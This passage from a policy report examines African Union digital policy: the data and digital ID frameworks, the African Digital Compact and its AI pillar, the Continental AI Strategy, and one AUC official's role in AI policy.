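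The digital ID framework took 22 months to appear on the AU's website, compared with less than six for the data framework. Governments may have had the text sooner, but the delay was awkward given the AUC's own timetable. Woodmatas had told the 2021 forum that the first phase, on laws and governance, would run through 2022, with technical specifications following in 2023 and 2024. The first phase should therefore have ended almost a year before the public could easily find the framework.

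### Progress by 2025 and 2026

The data framework has led to more follow-up work than the digital ID framework. It urged states to ratify the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which in July 2021 had ten of the 15 ratifications it needed. The convention entered into force on 8 June 2023, according to MyJoyOnline. The framework may have encouraged the last few states to ratify, but the AU had been asking for ratifications since 2014.

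In May 2025 the AU posted guidelines for including data provisions in digital trade protocols. They build on the data framework's recommendation to address access to data in negotiations under the African Continental Free Trade Area, the continent's trade agreement. Trade law could be the stronger route, because it can bind the states that ratify it. ENA's *Africa is taking a giant leap in digital trade* reports that the Executive Council was due to consider eight draft annexes to the agreement's digital trade protocol.

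The mechanism for cross-border flows, the common data categories and an open data strategy were still drafts at the December 2025 workshop, according to Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*. No later document found shows that the AU's policy organs have adopted them. The Kenyan lender would therefore still have to work through each country's law separately.

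No document found contains the technical specifications for digital ID that the AUC had planned for 2023 and 2024, or shows a country issuing the common credential. Jonathan Marskell of the World Bank warned at the 2021 forum that the framework was "high level" and that someone would have to translate it into details. He also said that cross-border digital ID did not yet have many uses in Africa, though he expected trade and online payments to create more. Weak demand may explain part of the delay.

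Regional bodies and pairs of countries have gone further on their own. Biometric Update's *IGF discussions advance push for interoperable digital ID in Africa* mentions an agreement between Namibia and Botswana to accept each other's digital IDs. In West Africa, officials validated a strategy for recognising ID credentials across the region in August 2025. But Biometric Update's *Stakeholders validate strategy on digital ID interoperability in West Africa* notes that Burkina Faso and Niger, two of the five countries in the project behind the strategy, had left the regional bloc, which made their further participation uncertain.

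The closest thing to the AUC's plan is a pilot run by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that also contributed to both AU frameworks. The pilot is connecting the ID systems of Benin, Ghana and Rwanda. Macdonald (2026), in *Smart Africa moves cross-border digital ID interoperability toward live testing*, reported that the three countries were preparing tests in air and land travel. Two days later, Xinhua reported in *Benin, Ghana, Rwanda advance cross-border digital ID pilot* (2026) that they had made their first connections to a shared data exchange. An automated airport gate could use the exchange to check a traveller directly against the home country's official records.

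The AU framework had called for coordination with Smart Africa's pilots, so the project is partly in line with what the Executive Council endorsed, but its design appears to differ on privacy. If the gate in Kigali sends a live query to Benin's records, Benin can learn where its citizen is. The IDC-ID would let a verifier check a signature without telling the issuer which service the holder was using.

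## The African Digital Compact and the Continental AI Strategy

At a session of the STC-CICT in Addis Ababa in November 2023, Africa's communications ministers approved an outline of a continental AI strategy and asked the AUC for the full text. They also asked it for an African Digital Compact in time for the United Nations' Summit of the Future in September 2024. The two assignments took the AUC further into AI policy.

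UN members planned to use that summit to adopt a Global Digital Compact on international cooperation in internet access, data, online safety and AI. The AUC wanted African governments to agree on a common position first. In the preface to the African compact, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then AUC chairperson, urged them to "speak with a unified voice" in the talks. Fifty-four of the UN's 193 members are African, so a shared position could carry more weight than most of these countries have individually.

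The African Union dated the finished compact July 2024, after the UN negotiations it was meant to inform had begun. An appendix still offers guidance for the "forthcoming" negotiations, and several headings still include the word "proposed". The AUC probably wrote and shared much of the text earlier in the year, since the ministers had wanted a special session in early 2024 to consider it.

### The team and the ten pillars

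The compact's acknowledgements credit the team that prepared it under the overall guidance of Commissioner Abou-Zeid. Its members were Kamugisha Kazaura, Waleed Hamdi, Adil Sulieman as team coordinator, Moses Bayingana as senior policy officer and Mihret Woodmatas as senior ICT expert. Ten members of the AU's Cyber Security Expert Group also contributed, and GIZ gave technical support. The acknowledgements do not link Bayingana to a particular chapter.

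The compact has ten pillars. The first two cover affordable internet access and the infrastructure behind it, such as broadband networks and data centres. Three more cover environmentally sustainable development, support for start-ups and small firms, and open-source software for public services. The rest cover cybersecurity and data protection, digital skills, AI, digital rights and privacy, and Africa's role in global digital governance. Under several pillars, governments are to pass laws and attract investment, and multilateral organisations are to supply money and expertise.

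The appendix for negotiators also repeats numerical targets from earlier AU documents. By 2030, everyone in Africa should have a connection of at least 6 megabits per second, at no more than one US cent per megabyte, on an African-made device costing at most USD 100. At that maximum price, a gigabyte would cost about USD 10, and someone using the connection at full speed would spend that in 22 minutes. The appendix also gives a lower target from the AU's plan for 2024–2033, the same speed for 80% of the population, without explaining how the two targets relate.

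The cybersecurity experts seem to have strongly influenced the appendix. Most of its six guiding principles concern the conduct of states online, including non-interference, the peaceful settlement of disputes and a duty to prevent harmful cyber activity from their own territory. In places, the pages on implementation discuss cybersecurity strategies where a reader would expect them to discuss the compact as a whole.

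The compact's main new institution is an African Digital Cooperation Forum, which would bring together governments, companies, civil society and donors to design and finance joint projects. An advisory board would set its direction and a steering committee would oversee the projects. The forum would hold an annual summit, run working groups on subjects such as digital health and financial technology, and have a "policy lab" for testing draft rules before countries adopt them. The compact gives no budget, headquarters or start date for the forum. This is a serious gap, because the forum was also supposed to help raise money for the rest of the compact.

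### What the UN adopted

The African compact and the UN text agree on most subjects, but that is weak evidence of African influence. The AUC's drafters already had a UN draft and arranged one chapter under eight themes to match it. The requests that would have required other countries to give up money or power are more useful to examine.

The African Digital Compact and the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* have similar aims on access. The introduction to the *Global Digital Compact* commits countries to cooperation that closes "all digital divides between and within countries". That goal is about as broad as African negotiators could have sought, but it does not itself fund infrastructure such as cables.

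The African compact also called for fair representation of African nations in international digital forums. The UN text comes closest to this in its fifth objective, which ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces. That objective provides for an independent scientific panel on AI with "balanced geographic representation" and a global dialogue on AI governance that includes governments. African scientists should therefore have places on the panel, but the panel assesses evidence, so those places do not give African governments a say over any rules.

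The details of both bodies were left for later talks, which began in January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. African countries therefore still needed a common position after the summit.

The UN text is weaker on funding than the African compact, which repeatedly calls on multilateral organisations for financial as well as technical support. According to the UN's summary of its commitments, a web page also called *Global Digital Compact*, countries are to develop partnerships for building AI capacity and "consider options for a Global Fund on AI", but the wording on the fund does not oblige anyone to contribute.

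The African appendix also repeats an older AU demand that the institutions running the internet become more global and better represent developing countries. The UN summary lists the goal of keeping the internet open, global, stable and secure, which governments could do without reforming any institution. The UN plans to review the compact in the third quarter of 2027, when African governments could raise these points again.

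### The compact's pillar on AI

The eighth pillar is the clearest documented link between Bayingana and AI policy. It is based on the view that AI could create industries and jobs in Africa if countries deal with the social, security, ethical and legal problems it brings. Its measures fall into six groups: governance, economic benefits, capabilities, risks, investment and international cooperation.

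For governance, each country would write a national AI strategy and adopt "risk-based" regulation, which puts stricter requirements on uses that could do more harm, so a hospital's diagnostic system would face tougher checks than a music recommendation app. National and regional oversight bodies would monitor AI developments and compliance with ethical standards. The pillar does not specify whether these bodies could fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, and they may achieve little without such powers.

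To gain more from AI, governments would use it in public services, education, health and farming, and share what they learn. They would also support research and encourage "data pools", collections of African data that developers could use to train AI models. A model trained mainly on data from elsewhere may fail on local languages or crops. Cross-border pools would depend on the common data rules that the AUC was still drafting in December 2025.

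The group on risks has four measures:

- reduce bias in AI systems, and the gaps between men and women and between cities and the countryside
- teach people to recognise AI-generated falsehoods and hate speech
- upgrade cybersecurity to "ensure highest standards of AI safety and security"
- assess what AI means for peace and security in Africa

The last two groups include incentives for start-ups, a network of research centres, and the inclusion of AI in the AU's partnerships with other regions. African countries would also take part in international talks on AI governance. The pillar has no deadlines or budget, but it provides for monitoring how far member states have adopted AI.

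The main text titles the pillar "Development and Adoption of Artificial Intelligence", and most of the measures there are about using more AI. The appendix, which gives guidance to negotiators, titles it "Ethical Development and Application", and the summary stresses transparency, accountability and continental guidelines on ethics. A diplomat who read only the appendix would have gone into the UN talks with a more cautious position than the main text's.

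AI was also only one of ten subjects. Speakers at a webinar summarised in Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* treated internet access, digital public infrastructure, data protection, skills and cooperation as fundamental priorities, but did not include AI among them.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The AUC's fuller treatment of the subject is in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Executive Council adopted at its session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, addressing its risks, building capabilities such as computing power and skills, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and attracting investment. Fifteen action areas follow from these:

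1. AI governance and regulation
2. Use of AI in the public sector
3. Use in priority sectors such as farming, health and education
4. Use by private companies
5. Support for AI start-ups
6. Datasets and computing infrastructure
7. Reliable information and media literacy
8. Skills and talent
9. Research and innovation
10. Ethical principles
11. Technical standards for safety and security
12. Public and private investment
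13. Cooperation within Africa
14. African participation in global AI governance
15. Partnerships with the rest of the world

Most of the work falls to national governments. When the strategy came out, six countries (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had their own AI strategies. The AUC planned to help the others, adapting its support to each country's electricity supply, internet access and skills.

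The timetable has two phases. In 2025 and 2026, the AUC and governments would set up institutions, raise money and begin all the activities. After a review in 2027, the main projects would start in 2028. This is slow for a technology that changes within months. By the time those projects begin, the strategy's account of AI will be about four years old. The 2027 review could correct for this, but its stated purpose is to refine the indicators and improve implementation.

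The Continental AI Strategy calls for African governments and companies to be the main investors in AI, so that the continent controls its own AI capabilities. It also acknowledges that private African finance for AI is "insignificant", so it still depends on outside donors. It plans a regional fund and two financing forums by 2030.

### Safety and security in the strategy

The strategy's chapter on safety defines a safe and secure AI system as one that keeps out unauthorised people, does not leak data, and has operators who quickly detect and contain any breach. This is mostly a definition of computer security. AI safety researchers usually also use "safe" to mean that a system behaves as its developers intend even when nobody has attacked it.

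The chapter's list of threats, which the drafters took from a British government paper, is broader than the chapter's definition. It includes fraud, child abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in elections and institutions, and physical dangers from AI that companies and armies build into power grids or weapons. The drafters were also concerned about escalation between armed forces. If one side's AI system wrongly predicts an attack, that side may put its troops on alert. The other side's system may then classify the alert as a threat, and each response makes the next one more likely.

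The chapter does not discuss advanced systems acting outside human control. The strategy comes closest in its chapter on global governance, which recommends that the AUC lead Africa's participation in debates on AI's "planetary and existential risks". The strategy does not develop the point or offer an African position on it.

The AUC would host an annual conference on AI safety and security, where governments, companies and international organisations would exchange experience. It would also establish an expert group on AI's effect on peace and security in Africa and on African participation in global talks on that subject. A new centre of excellence would analyse the risks to digital networks, political systems and critical infrastructure.

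### Progress on the strategy

Since the strategy's adoption, the AUC has been active on AI mostly through high-level meetings. ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025) reports that the AUC's new chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at a global AI summit in Kigali in April 2025. In a speech in Kigali, Rwandan President Paul Kagame thanked the AU, Smart Africa and the International Telecommunication Union for championing the creation of an Africa AI Council.

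The meeting closest to the proposed annual safety conference took place in Addis Ababa the next month. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), a press release dated 17 May, describes a policy dialogue on developing and regulating AI. The AUC held it with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, and planned another around the AU summit in February 2026. A recurring meeting co-hosted by a security institute could serve much of the conference's purpose. But the press release's headline is about investment, inclusion and innovation, and the AUC did not present the meeting as the safety conference.

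On 30 September 2025, the AUC's deputy chairperson gave a keynote speech at a G20 meeting on AI for Africa. The speech, which the African Union published, fits the strategy's recommendation to use the AU's G20 membership to form partnerships on AI.

It is unclear whether the AUC held the February 2026 dialogue, or whether the expert group or a conference under the strategy's title existed by late 2026. The problem the expert group was meant to address seems to have persisted. In April 2026, Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* recommended that the AU take part in UN discussions on lethal weapons. Almost two years earlier, the strategy had described African participation in such talks as limited. The Stimson brief also called for national AI oversight mechanisms, which were already among the measures in the African Digital Compact.

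### Bayingana's involvement in AI policy

The acknowledgements of the two July 2024 texts name the same leaders but different policy staff.

| AUC official | African Digital Compact | Continental AI Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Amani Abou-Zeid, commissioner | Named | Named |
| Kamugisha Kazaura, director | Named | Named |
| Waleed Hamdi, head of division | Named | Named |
| Adil Sulieman | Named, team coordinator | Not named |
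| Moses Bayingana | Named, senior policy officer | Not named |
| Mihret Woodmatas | Named, senior ICT expert | Not named |
| Souhila Amazouz | Not named | Named, oversaw coordination |

The simplest explanation for Bayingana's absence from the strategy is that the division split the work. Sulieman, Bayingana and Woodmatas prepared the compact, while Amazouz coordinated the strategy. Sulieman and Woodmatas were also absent from the strategy, so Bayingana's absence does not suggest that his superiors kept him away from AI in particular.

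Bayingana's absence from the strategy's acknowledgements suggests that he had no leading role in it. The acknowledgements list about 45 contributors from other AUC departments, regional bodies, UN agencies and the AU's working group on AI, so a major contributor would probably have been included. He could still have commented on a draft or helped to prepare a meeting without being credited. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) does not help to settle this, because its acknowledgements credit only organisations.

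His link to AI through the compact may also be weaker than it appears. Parts of the AI pillar match the strategy almost word for word. Both texts contain the phrase "equity, justice and equal opportunities to all African citizens", for example, and both call for participation in global AI talks so that "African perspectives and interests are preserved". The pillar also refers to the principles in the AU's AI strategy. The compact team probably took much of the pillar from drafts of the strategy, which Amazouz's group was preparing at the same time. If so, Bayingana may have written none of the pillar, even though he was on the compact team.

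Web and news searches found no speech, panel appearance or interview in which Bayingana discusses AI. His personal views on the subject are unknown, and the positions in the compact and the strategy are those of the African Union.

At least one of his colleagues, Sulieman, has spoken publicly about AI. He represented the AU at a session on open-source AI at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum. The speaker list in Digital Watch's *Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* lists him as a senior policy advisor in the Information Society Division. In the session's captions, IGF's *Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), the moderator thanks him for "stepping in for the African Union", which may mean that he replaced another official, whom she does not name.
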